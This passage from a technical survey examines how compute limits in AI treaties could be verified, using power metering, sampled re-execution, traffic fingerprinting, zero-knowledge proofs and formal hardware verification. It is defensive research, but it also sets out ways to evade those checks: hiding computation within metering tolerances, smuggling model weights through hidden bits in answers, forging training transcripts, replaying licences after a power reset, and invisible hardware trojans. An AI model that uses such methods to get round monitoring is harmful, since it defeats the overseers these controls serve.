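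*Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is much easier to predict a chip's energy use from its work than to infer its work from its energy use. Their model predicts a B200's energy use with an average error of 0.69%, but it needs counts of what the chip did, including its arithmetic and data transfers. They also rewrote a standard matrix multiplication so that it used 5.6% less energy for the same calculation. That saving is larger than the 0.05-picojoule allowance, which is 2–5% of the declared energy use. A verifier therefore has to re-execute the prover's own program, because another program for the same calculation could use a different amount of energy.

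The third row of the table assumes that the prover wants to do useful work. The earlier figure of 0.51 picojoules for hidden computation came from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. To get a more realistic figure, the researchers ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a public language model, on real text in two configurations. The more efficient one used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. They do not claim that all useful work takes this much energy, so a prover with a more efficient method could hide more computation than the third row allows.

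The fourth row excludes the cold-chip reading because a chip that is working or holding data throughout the period cannot draw so little power. About two-thirds of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead. A trusted measurement of the overhead would cut β to 0.030.

How useful a β of 0.059 would be depends on the ceiling and the size of the facility, because β is a share of the facility's capacity. Even with every restriction in the table, ten thousand A100s could perform 10²⁴ hidden operations in 63 days, but they would need 17 years to perform 10²⁶.

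### Assumptions behind the figures

- The meter is trustworthy and covers all the power. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.
- The declared work really ran. A meter cannot confirm this, and if the prover invented some of the work, the energy and time set aside for it could go to hidden work instead.
- One GPU represents the rest. The measurements cover a single chip model, and there is no formula yet for a facility where many chips share power and cooling and the prover decides how to spread the declared work among them.
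- The clock stayed nearly constant. The computing platform did not let the researchers control it, and it varied by only about 3% while they measured the declared cost. A prover who can change it freely may have a wider range of costs, so even 1.16 could be too low.
- The chip's own energy counter is a fair substitute for an outside meter. Yang and Adámek (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, found that the built-in power sensor on A100s and H100s samples only 25% of the running time. Nvidia does not document whether the energy counter has the same gap. Kimpson and colleagues used steady, repetitive work, which should reduce the effect.

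An outside meter would not rely on the chip's counter, but it would also measure the electricity used by power conversion and cooling, which widens the overhead range. Baker and colleagues point out that a few standard meters may be enough for a whole data centre, while precise readings for each chip could require thousands of devices inside the servers.

### Why training detectors can still work

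The high detection rates in the classification studies are consistent with these results because the detectors of Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson rely on the shape of the current, while β depends only on total energy. A regular dip in the current can show that a chip is training, but not how many operations it performs between dips.

A detection rate also covers only the workloads and disguises that the researchers tried, while β is a worst case over everything the measured ranges allow. Kimpson and colleagues think the shape of the power signal might eventually help with the count too, since a real chip cannot change its power draw arbitrarily, but they did not test this.

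A rule against all undeclared work can rely on pattern detection, because the verifier only has to notice that something else ran. If a rule instead limits the size of training runs, total energy is only a weak guide to that size, as Kimpson and colleagues note in their study of facility meters. The verifier then has to get most of its evidence from checks on the declared work.

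## Checking declared work by re-running it or by cryptographic proof

The most direct way to check a declaration is to repeat the work and compare the results. Repeating all of it would take a second data centre as large as the first, so the verifier repeats a random sample. The prover must commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will pick. Otherwise it could prepare honest records for the sample and falsify the rest. The procedure has four steps:

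1. While the cluster works, the verifier receives and timestamps hashes of its inputs and outputs. The prover keeps the data.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The prover sends the matching data, along with the model's weights, to a facility that both sides trust. The facility checks the data against the recorded hashes.
4. The facility runs the computation again and tells the verifier only whether the results agree.

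### How many records to check

If a fraction *p* of the records is false, a single random check misses the fraud with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* = 0.1% of records are false and the verifier checks *k* = 3,200 records at random, the chance of missing every false record is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the verifier finds at least one with 96% probability. This probability is the same whether the prover has a million records or a trillion. If false records are ten times rarer, the verifier needs ten times as many checks to have the same chance of finding one.

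A ceiling on training computation determines how small a fraction of a site's computation matters. A hundred thousand H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 1.2×10²⁷ FLOP in a year, and 0.1% of that is just over the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴. A site of that size would need about 3,200 checks a year. To catch runs of 10²² FLOP, where the treaty begins to require approval, the verifier would need about 400,000. Both figures assume that every record represents the same amount of computation. If some jobs are much larger than others, the verifier should sample them in proportion to their size.

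The formula applies only to recorded jobs. A job that the prover never recorded cannot turn up in the sample, so the verifier also needs a reason to believe that the records are complete.

### The Secure Gateway Device

The proposal mentioned earlier to hash all of a data centre's traffic is meant to make the records complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every link to the outside world with a Secure Gateway Device. If a secret job's results left through a tapped link, their hash would not match any declared job.

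Each side has a reason to distrust a device built by the other. A prover's device might report false hashes, and a verifier's might pass on the prover's secrets. The design deals with outgoing traffic as follows:

1. Each side's random number generator commits to a number, then reveals it, and the device combines the two. Neither side can steer the result alone.
2. A processor overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender could choose freely, since the prover could hide messages in them. Where those parts have to be unpredictable, it uses the combined random numbers.
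3. The processor holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes messages hidden in their timing.
4. Another processor hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate fibre.

Passive splitters in the fibres divide the light, so each side gets its own copy of what the other side's processors send out and can recompute it. Neither side can use a splitter to alter the signal. Both sides therefore need to trust the optics, but they don't need a processor that they both trust.

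Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time, and such short messages are easy to guess from their hashes. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the verifier could hash every possible one-token message and look up the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens from its hash within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing many packets together.

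The prover has to store everything it may later need to produce. For 100,000 GPUs that each write 2,000 tokens per second, the worst case is 1,260 petabytes a year, a deliberately pessimistic estimate that allows 200 bytes of formatting for every token. Hard drives to hold that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while one typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, so the main uncertainty is how well the whole system would resist an attack. The design also leaves several gaps:

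- A prover could train a model secretly and use it inside the building, because the taps only control what leaves. Detecting this would take further taps between the chips or some other account of how they spend their time.
- Data could leave by another route, such as a radio signal or the power line, so inspectors have to monitor the site physically.
- The prover could fake hardware failures and use the moment at which an answer breaks off as a signal. At normal failure rates this carries only about 1,000 bits a day.
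- The prover could hide messages in the model's answers. If the re-run has to tolerate small differences, the prover can choose among the answers that would pass.

The last gap is by far the largest. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would get past a strict re-run. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, that comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Closing the gap depends on how exactly the facility can reproduce an answer.

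### Why identical runs differ

Computers round the result of each floating-point operation, so the order of additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the chip model, the software and how many requests it processes together. Most of the resulting differences in the sums are tiny, but sometimes one changes which token the model picks, and every later token may then change too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that answers vary even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its highest-scoring token. In one of the lab's tests, a 235-billion-parameter model answered the same prompt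 1,000 times at this setting and produced 80 different answers.

The laboratory also showed that special software can make the results identical on a fixed type of chip. According to Cankaya and colleagues, DeepSeek has released such software for a large production model, apparently with little loss of speed. A verifier with the same hardware and software and a log of the prover's settings could then demand an exact match. Many companies use several kinds of chip and change their software often, so a verifier may instead need a test that tolerates the differences this causes.

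### Testing answers token by token

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed such a test. It uses the fact that the random choices in a model's answer come from a seed, a number from which software generates all the "random" numbers that follow. If the verifier knows the seed, it can repeat those choices. The test, called Token-DiFR, works as follows:

1. The provider declares the model, its numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed.
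2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into its own copy of the model. This is typically three to five times as fast as writing the answer, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel.
3. At each position the model gives every possible token a score ℓ. The verifier adds the noise *g* that the seed produces, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and finds the token *v* with the highest total.
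4. If the provider's token *c* is a different one, the verifier records how far it fell short:

margin = (ℓ*ᵥ* + *T* × *gᵥ*) − (ℓ*c* + *T* × *gc*)

5. The verifier caps very large margins, averages over many tokens and compares the average with the results of honest machines.

If the verifier's top token scores 9.2 and the provider's scores 9.1, rounding could explain the difference. If the provider's token scores 6.2, it probably came from a different model or setting. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

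Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using roughly a million tokens for each configuration. The table shows results for the hardest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest results pooled from two kinds of GPU. Each figure is the chance that a deviating provider's batch scores worse than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Deviation from the declaration | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
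|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Stored context rounded to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The test therefore detects a cheaper, more heavily rounded model from a few hundred tokens, but it largely misses a small change of temperature. A verifier using the same kind of GPU and software as the provider could also detect the temperature change, from a few thousand tokens.

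The sampling formula doesn't quite apply to these results because it assumes that every check gives a definite answer. Suppose 0.1% of answers are misreported, and the verifier checks 3,200 answers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would get about 32 false flags and only about three true ones. The facility would have to re-run the flagged answers on matching hardware, ideally with exactly repeatable software, before accusing anyone.

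A second version of the test, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal values. It needed just two tokens to detect weights rounded to 4 bits, but the provider has to record extra data for each answer. The test also cannot establish that the model wrote the answer, because a provider could take text from elsewhere, run the declared model over it and record genuine values.

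Karvonen and colleagues also tested Token-DiFR on five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. They used temperature zero, which requires no seed. One service came close to the 16-bit reference, and another resembled an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference, so a high divergence score is a reason to investigate further.

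The verifier needs the model's weights to use either version of the method. Outsiders can test services that run open models, but a secret model must be re-run at the developer's premises or in the trusted facility. Karvonen and colleagues did not test the method on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject.

### Replaying part of a training run

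A training run takes far too much computation to repeat in full, and each step depends on the one before. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed checking it in segments. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals as checkpoints and records the data and settings it used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and tests whether the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. Shavit's training transcripts apply the same idea to treaties.

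Suppose a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has 10,000 segments. Replaying 300 of them takes 3% of the original computation, or about nine days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the model has 405 billion weights at two bytes each, the checkpoints fill 8.1 petabytes, and the developer also has to store the optimiser state. Longer segments would reduce storage, but each replay would take more computation.

If 1% of the segments in a training transcript are false, replaying 300 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. But a prover could train a model in secret and insert its weights into the transcript at a single point. If that made one segment in 10,000 false, 300 random replays would find it only 3% of the time. Jia and colleagues therefore replay the segments in which the weights changed most.

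Later work showed that this is not enough, because the verifier has to accept small differences between runs and a forger can exploit that tolerance. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) made false transcripts that passed the check and took less computation than real training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023) found forgeries that took even less computation and worked against more versions of the check. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

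*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two defences against forged training transcripts. The developer must fix its random seed in advance, which leaves it less freedom to construct a false history. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data that the transcript lists just before it, because models briefly overfit to data they were just trained on. These checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time, though new attacks could still evade them. Under Shavit's plan, a forged transcript would also have to match the hashes that the chips recorded during the run.

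Exactly repeatable training would remove the tolerance. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that repeatability slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%. When developers split each layer of a model across several chips, as they often do for the largest models, the available repeatable software loses 64–89% of the bandwidth between those chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this loss.

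### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody has to re-run anything for the verifier, and the prover doesn't have to hand over its weights. For inference, the statement to prove is that the model with a given commitment produces a given answer from a given prompt. A commitment works like a hash, but the prover can later reveal selected values and show that they belong to it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main building blocks:

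1. The prover converts the model to whole numbers and writes its computation as equations. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number (only remainders count), so it involves no rounding errors.
2. The prover runs the model and commits to the weights and to the intermediate values.
3. Matrix multiplications are very large sums, which the prover justifies with a method called sumcheck. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a short formula, which halves the number of terms still to check. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. If the prover starts with a false total, it almost certainly ends with a false statement about a single value, which is easy to check.
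4. Some functions are awkward to write as equations. For these, a table lists every valid pair of input and output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table.
5. The prover reveals the few values that the final checks require and shows that they match its commitments.

The prover and verifier can avoid exchanging messages in every round if the prover computes each "random" number as a hash of the proof so far. The prover cannot predict this hash before it has fixed that part of the proof.

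The proof takes a lot of computing resources because it has to cover every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time. The proof's arithmetic also makes little use of the circuits that let GPUs run AI models quickly.

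### Proving times in 2026

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time on one GPU | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | A window of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | Yes |
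| VeriLoRA | 13 billion weights | One fine-tuning step | 249 seconds | Yes |

Proofs of inference have become much faster since zkLLM appeared in 2024. Solberg (2026) calculates that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token than zkLLM, though the times come from different GPUs and are not strictly comparable. Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. A single processor core can check that proof in 19 seconds.

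Sable covers a complete answer, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped, but it has two serious limits. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that a secret model would leak after about 20,000 proofs. The proof also applies only to a whole-number version of the model, whose preferred token matches the ordinary version's at 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, the whole-number version scored within 1.7 points of the original on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The proof would still cover the answers customers receive only if the company served them the whole-number version.

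FlashProve proves a model's inference while hiding its weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented it in November and mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as one possible use. The model it proves has 401 billion weights but uses only 16 billion of them for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the original computation. According to Solberg, each proof by default checks only one new token, the model's top choice after a window of 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of an answer but applies a looser test, and neither setting checks the random choice of tokens.

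A proof does not show that the committed model performs well or that it is large. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) showed that a provider can produce a valid proof using weights that make the computation trivial. The verifier therefore needs to know that the commitment belongs to the model an evaluator tested. If the rule limits computation, the verifier also needs separate evidence of how much computation the chips performed.

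### Proofs of training

Proofs of training are much further from frontier scale. VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model, and proving each step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. At 249 seconds a step, 10,000 steps would take 29 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds per step for a small add-on, or about two days for 10,000 steps. It also combines the steps into one proof, which a laptop can check in 0.18 seconds.

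Some systems prove less than the whole training process. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an auditor choose test data, then proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on it. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training took. The estimated proving time for a 13-billion-weight model is 131 seconds, calculated by adding separate measurements of the individual operations. Such a proof can confirm that a model has learned something, but it cannot show how much computation the developer used. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that its committed weights came from its committed data. Auditors can then ask further questions about the weights or the data, such as whether the data contained something forbidden.

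Baker and colleagues put the overhead of proving a full training run at about 500,000 times the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could bring the extra cost during training down to 2–10%, mainly by proving only a sample:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, the data and the initial weights.
2. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, while taps hash the traffic between servers.
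3. An auditor picks a step. The developer re-runs it on its own GPUs and proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match the earlier hashes.

The proof would cover the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic, so the developer would not have to convert the model to whole numbers. For a $100 million run, the 2–10% would come to $2–10 million, not counting the proofs themselves. Nobody has built the system, so these are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning, or models such as Llama 4 Maverick that use only some of their weights for each token.

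### Re-execution and proof compared

| | Re-execution | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking an answer | At most about as much as producing it | About 40 to 95 times as much |
| Secrecy | The facility handles the weights and users' data | The weights stay with the prover, though the verifier may see the prompt and answer |
| Trust | Both sides must trust the facility | The verifier relies on cryptography and on its own checking software |
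| Training | Feasible in segments, but known schemes are open to forgery | Feasible for small fine-tuning runs |

The higher cost of proofs matters less if the verifier checks only a sample of answers. Proving 3,200 answers of 4,096 tokens with Sable would take about 82 GPU-hours and cost about $205. A large company could easily afford that, even at several times the price. It would find it harder to accept having to serve every customer the whole-number version of the model.

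For a secret frontier model, the choice between re-execution and proof depends mostly on whether the two sides can agree on a facility. If they can, re-execution takes less computation and works with models as companies already run them. It also lets the verifier measure how much energy the declared work needs, which tightens the limit a power meter places on hidden computation. If they can't agree, they can use a proof, which doesn't require such a facility, but the software that produces and checks it still has to be right. Solberg notes that FlashProve's developers used the proof checker Lean to prove its protocol secure, but only tested the programs that implement it.

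Neither re-running declared work nor proving it cryptographically shows that the cluster did nothing else, so both methods need a complete record of the traffic or another way to account for the chips' time. Both are also more mature for inference than for training. One response is to start with a rule that monitored chips may only run inference on approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, reports growing interest in this approach but warns against relying on it alone. Such a rule could support a pause on all training, but an agreement that permits training up to a limit would need methods of verifying training that are still missing.

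## Formally verifying the control hardware and firmware

Operating licences, guarantee processors and attestation all depend on a small amount of control logic, and one mistake in it can disable the control on every chip of the same design. Engineers cannot test this logic exhaustively. A 64-bit licence number alone has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and testing a billion of them a second would take about 585 years.

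In formal verification, engineers write a model of how each possible input changes the design's state, along with a specification of what must always hold. A tool then shows that no allowed sequence of inputs breaks the specification.

### Model checking, theorem proving and equivalence checking

A model checker examines every state the design can reach, usually by reasoning about large groups of states at once. If a sequence of events violates the specification, the tool outputs it as a counterexample. Model checking is largely automatic, but each extra stored bit can double the number of states, so engineers mostly use it on single blocks of a chip.

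In theorem proving, a person or an AI model writes a proof, and a proof checker confirms each step. This works for much larger systems, but somebody has to find the proof. It would suit rival states well, because each could run its own proof checker without having to trust whoever wrote the proof.

Equivalence checking compares two versions of the same design, such as an engineer's description of a circuit and the network of logic gates that software generates from it. It can show that the translation did not change the circuit's behavior, but both versions may contain the same mistake. In a similar check on software, a tool converts the source code and compiled program of the seL4 kernel, described below, into a common form and compares them one short piece at a time, according to the blog microkerneldude.

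### A licence-checking circuit

Suppose a chip needs an operating licence to run at full speed. Its licence circuit has three states:

- **Licensed:** some allowance is left, and the chip runs at full speed.
- **Expired:** the allowance is zero. The chip runs slowly and can accept a new licence.
- **Locked:** three licences in a row have failed the check. The chip runs slowly and accepts nothing until an inspector unlocks it.

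The circuit stores the number of the last licence it accepted. It accepts another only if the regulator's signature is valid and the new number is higher than the stored one.

Engineers specify such circuits in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. Below, G means "at every moment from now on", X means "from the next step", → means "implies", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

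The first property is that the chip runs at full speed only with a valid, unexpired licence:

G (full speed → (valid licence ∧ allowance > 0))

The second is that the circuit never accepts a used licence again. For every licence number *n*:

G (accept(*n*) → X G ¬accept(*n*))

Now suppose the designer keeps the stored number in ordinary memory, which resets to zero when the power goes off. A model checker would find this counterexample:

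| Step | Event | State afterwards | Stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chip powers on | Expired | 0 |
| 2 | Licence 1 arrives and the circuit accepts it | Licensed | 1 |
| 3 | The owner turns the power off and on | Expired | 0 |
| 4 | Licence 1 arrives again and the circuit accepts it | Licensed | 1 |

The owner could run the chip forever on one licence. The first property holds at every step, so an engineer who had specified only that property would have completed the proof without finding the fault. The tool would also miss the fault if the model did not include power cuts.

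The fix is to keep the number in permanent memory and write it there before raising the allowance. If the allowance were raised first, a power cut before the number was written would leave the licence usable again. With the fix, a badly timed power cut could make an honest owner lose an unused licence, which the regulator would have to replace. The specification also needs a third property, that an expired chip accepts a new and valid licence, because a chip that never runs at full speed satisfies the first two.

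Many tools check only a limited number of clock cycles from the start. That is enough to find the reset error, but Petrie's example licence lasts 10¹⁵ cycles, so a check of the first thousand would not reach its expiry. To cover all cycles, engineers add a helper assertion, an extra fact that remains true from each step to the next. Here, the assertion could be that the stored number is at least as high as every number accepted so far, so a used licence fails the check however long the chip has been running. Finding helper assertions takes skill, and *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (2026) uses AI agents to find them.

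### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls the memory and devices that each program may use. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 8,700 lines of C code at the time of the first proof in 2009. The proof covered 7,500 of them and was 200,000 lines long. It established that the code does what a separate, more abstract specification describes. Later proofs showed that the kernel stops programs from changing or reading each other's data without permission.

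Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the effort:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Building general proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving that the code matches the specification | 11.5 |
| Proving the security properties | 4.1 |
| Proving that the finished program matches the code | 2 |

Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code, and verification found another 144. The general tools are reusable, so Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a similar new kernel would take six person-years. Proving an additional property can take much less work. The proof that programs cannot change each other's data without permission took only 7.4 person-months, because the researchers could prove it for the short specification and carry the result over to the code. The same approach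 could save work on a control processor whose rules change over time.

The proof has since grown to 1.3 million lines, and seL4's *Fact Sheet* reports no violation of a verified property since 2009. That record depends on the assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work as modelled and be free of tampering. About 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. Devices that access memory directly must be absent or behave correctly.

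The assumption about devices is awkward for AI because accelerators access the host's memory directly. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) lists adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them as work still to do. Dalrymple came up with the original FlexHEG concept, the sealed guarantee processor described earlier.

### DARPA's HACMS programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Researchers started with a hobbyist quadcopter, rewriting about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code using formal methods and dividing its main computer into isolated partitions. They then applied the same approach to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, whose original software the attackers had easily taken over.

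DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the attackers had six weeks to break into the new version and failed. DARPA then gave them control of the partition that ran the camera, and they could neither leave it nor disrupt the rest of the helicopter. The result was the same in flight with two test pilots on board. The air project, which used seL4, cost US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld.

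Dalrymple cites HACMS as evidence that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs, but a failed six-week attack can't establish that, since a state could spend years attacking a chip it owns. The camera test is more directly useful for AI governance because it suggests that a data centre's large and changing AI software could stay unverified, as long as engineers verify the much smaller part that separates it from the licence check.

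### The OpenTitan root of trust

Petrie and Aarne note that a guarantee processor can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and suggest starting from existing open-source processors. OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust that already ships in Chromebooks, is an obvious candidate.

OpenTitan's *Formal Verification Setup* describes three sets of proofs, which cover functional blocks, common parts such as counters and queues, and standard security countermeasures. In *Security Verification of the OpenTitan Hardware Root of Trust*, Oberg, Rizzo and Kastner (2023) instead tracked where secret information can flow, and found weaknesses that led to changes in the hardware.

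All this work still left mistakes. In November 2026, *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin et al.) used AI agents to search three open-source root-of-trust projects for bugs. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs, though some of these may be the same bug found in separate runs. Eight were in OpenTitan, including five in the hardware design, which nobody can patch once a chip is manufactured. The two OpenTitan scans cost $194 in total.

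The researchers are withholding details until the projects have fixed the bugs, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were in formally verified blocks. A scan that finds no bugs does not replace a proof, because it can miss bugs. In a separate test, the better of two AI models found only 17 of 34 known bugs in Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips.

Proofs about separate blocks can also miss problems in how the blocks interact. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, examined one block of an open-source Nvidia accelerator and found that it forwarded 30 of 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. This is a security hole unless another part of the chip has already checked, so a proof about this block would have to state whether it assumes that earlier check.

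Chipmakers use formal methods too. Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on small control processors inside Nvidia's GPUs "appears to be formally verified". A rival state would still want to see the specification and check the proof for itself.

### Physical attacks and side channels

A proof about the licence circuit assumes that its gates work as the model describes. Someone with physical access can briefly disturb the power supply so that a chip skips a check or misreads a bit. To guard against such faults, OpenTitan's start-up code represents "true" and "false" by two 11-bit numbers that differ in eight places, so one flipped bit cannot turn one into the other. Engineers can include some of these faults in the model to check that such countermeasures work, as *SYNFI* (2022) does for OpenTitan's design before manufacture. The result covers only the kinds of fault modelled, and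 an attacker may cause others.

Side channels are unintended signals, such as the time or power a calculation takes, that can reveal secrets. Klein and colleagues write that seL4 has known hidden channels that its confidentiality proof does not cover, because the formal models do not represent time. This is a serious problem for attestation, which depends on a private key, but matters little for a licence check that uses only a public key.

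### Circuits altered during manufacture

Engineers prove properties of a design file, which a factory then turns into a chip. Most chip designers use another company's factory. An employee there, or someone who intercepts the files on the way, could add a malicious circuit that the proof does not cover.

Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Detailed scans usually destroy the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. By the sampling formula given earlier, a few hundred scans would probably include an altered chip if 1% of the chips had been altered, but the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration.

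Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, found that inspecting a chip with an electron microscope might not reveal malicious changes to its design. Designers assemble chips from a library of standard cells, each of which performs a simple logical operation. The researchers studied electron microscope images of four chips with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. All four chips' libraries contained cells that perform different operations but look the same or nearly the same in the images. The problem was worst at 28 nanometres, and current AI accelerators have much finer features. The researchers used such cells to design a backdoor for Ibex, the processor core in OpenTitan, that this kind of inspection would not reveal.

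More sensitive imaging might tell some of these cells apart, but imaging a whole chip this way would be expensive. The study also considered only swaps between standard cells, and a dishonest factory could make subtler changes. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers identify the ambiguous cells and avoid them, which should add little chip area and barely reduce speed. Designers of a new guarantee processor could follow this advice, but it can't help with accelerators already made.

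Inspectors can also look for malicious circuits by running programs on the chip. Such circuits tend to stay inactive until a rare combination of events occurs, so ordinary tests seldom trigger them. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria et al., 2026) used a language model to write programs that cause rare events, based on the public design of a similar processor. On two other processors, whose designs the method did not use, the programs triggered over 80% of the rarest 5% of events. Both were small, open-source and far simpler than an accelerator. A malicious circuit could also depend on an event the programs failed to trigger.

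Petrie and Aarne propose a safeguard that doesn't require finding the alteration. Three guarantee processors from different manufacturers would run the same instructions, and the majority result would be accepted. A malicious circuit in one processor could not then approve a forbidden job by itself. The safeguard fails if two of the manufacturers collude, so the signatories would have to choose manufacturers with opposing interests.

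### AI and the cost of proof

The basic seL4 proof took about nine times as much work as writing the kernel. AI is now taking over much of this kind of work, most visibly in mathematics. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, cites two examples from August 2026. Axiom Math published a computer-checked library of about 92,000 lines on the gaps between prime numbers. Anthropic's model Claude proved a new result about the Riemann zeta function in about a day and a half, and Anthropic published a computer-checked version of the proof.

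AI agents have also begun to write proofs about working software. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of production code, more than twice as much as the original seL4 proof covered. The agents wrote the proofs on their own, and the proof checker Lean confirmed them. The verified code includes SHA-3, a standard hash function of the kind used in secure boot. Only six months earlier, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) had used an seL4 theorem, which experts prove in three steps, to show why language models struggled with such work.

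For hardware, *Rtl2lean* (2026) translates circuit designs into Lean and generates theorems about them. It produced 403 theorems for six designs, and every proof succeeded. But because the software generated the theorems itself, this result doesn't show that they are the ones a regulator would need.

In the most ambitious hardware project, one specialist, Hickey, directed a small group of AI agents that wrote software, proofs and a simple processor in five weeks, using consumer subscriptions. Hickey submitted the processor for manufacture in August. Of the 902 one-bit storage cells in that version, 288 came from designs that Lean had checked, and the other 614 came from circuit descriptions that the agents wrote directly. Equivalence checkers then compared the circuit descriptions with the final network of gates. The chip does not exist yet, and delivery is due in May 2027.

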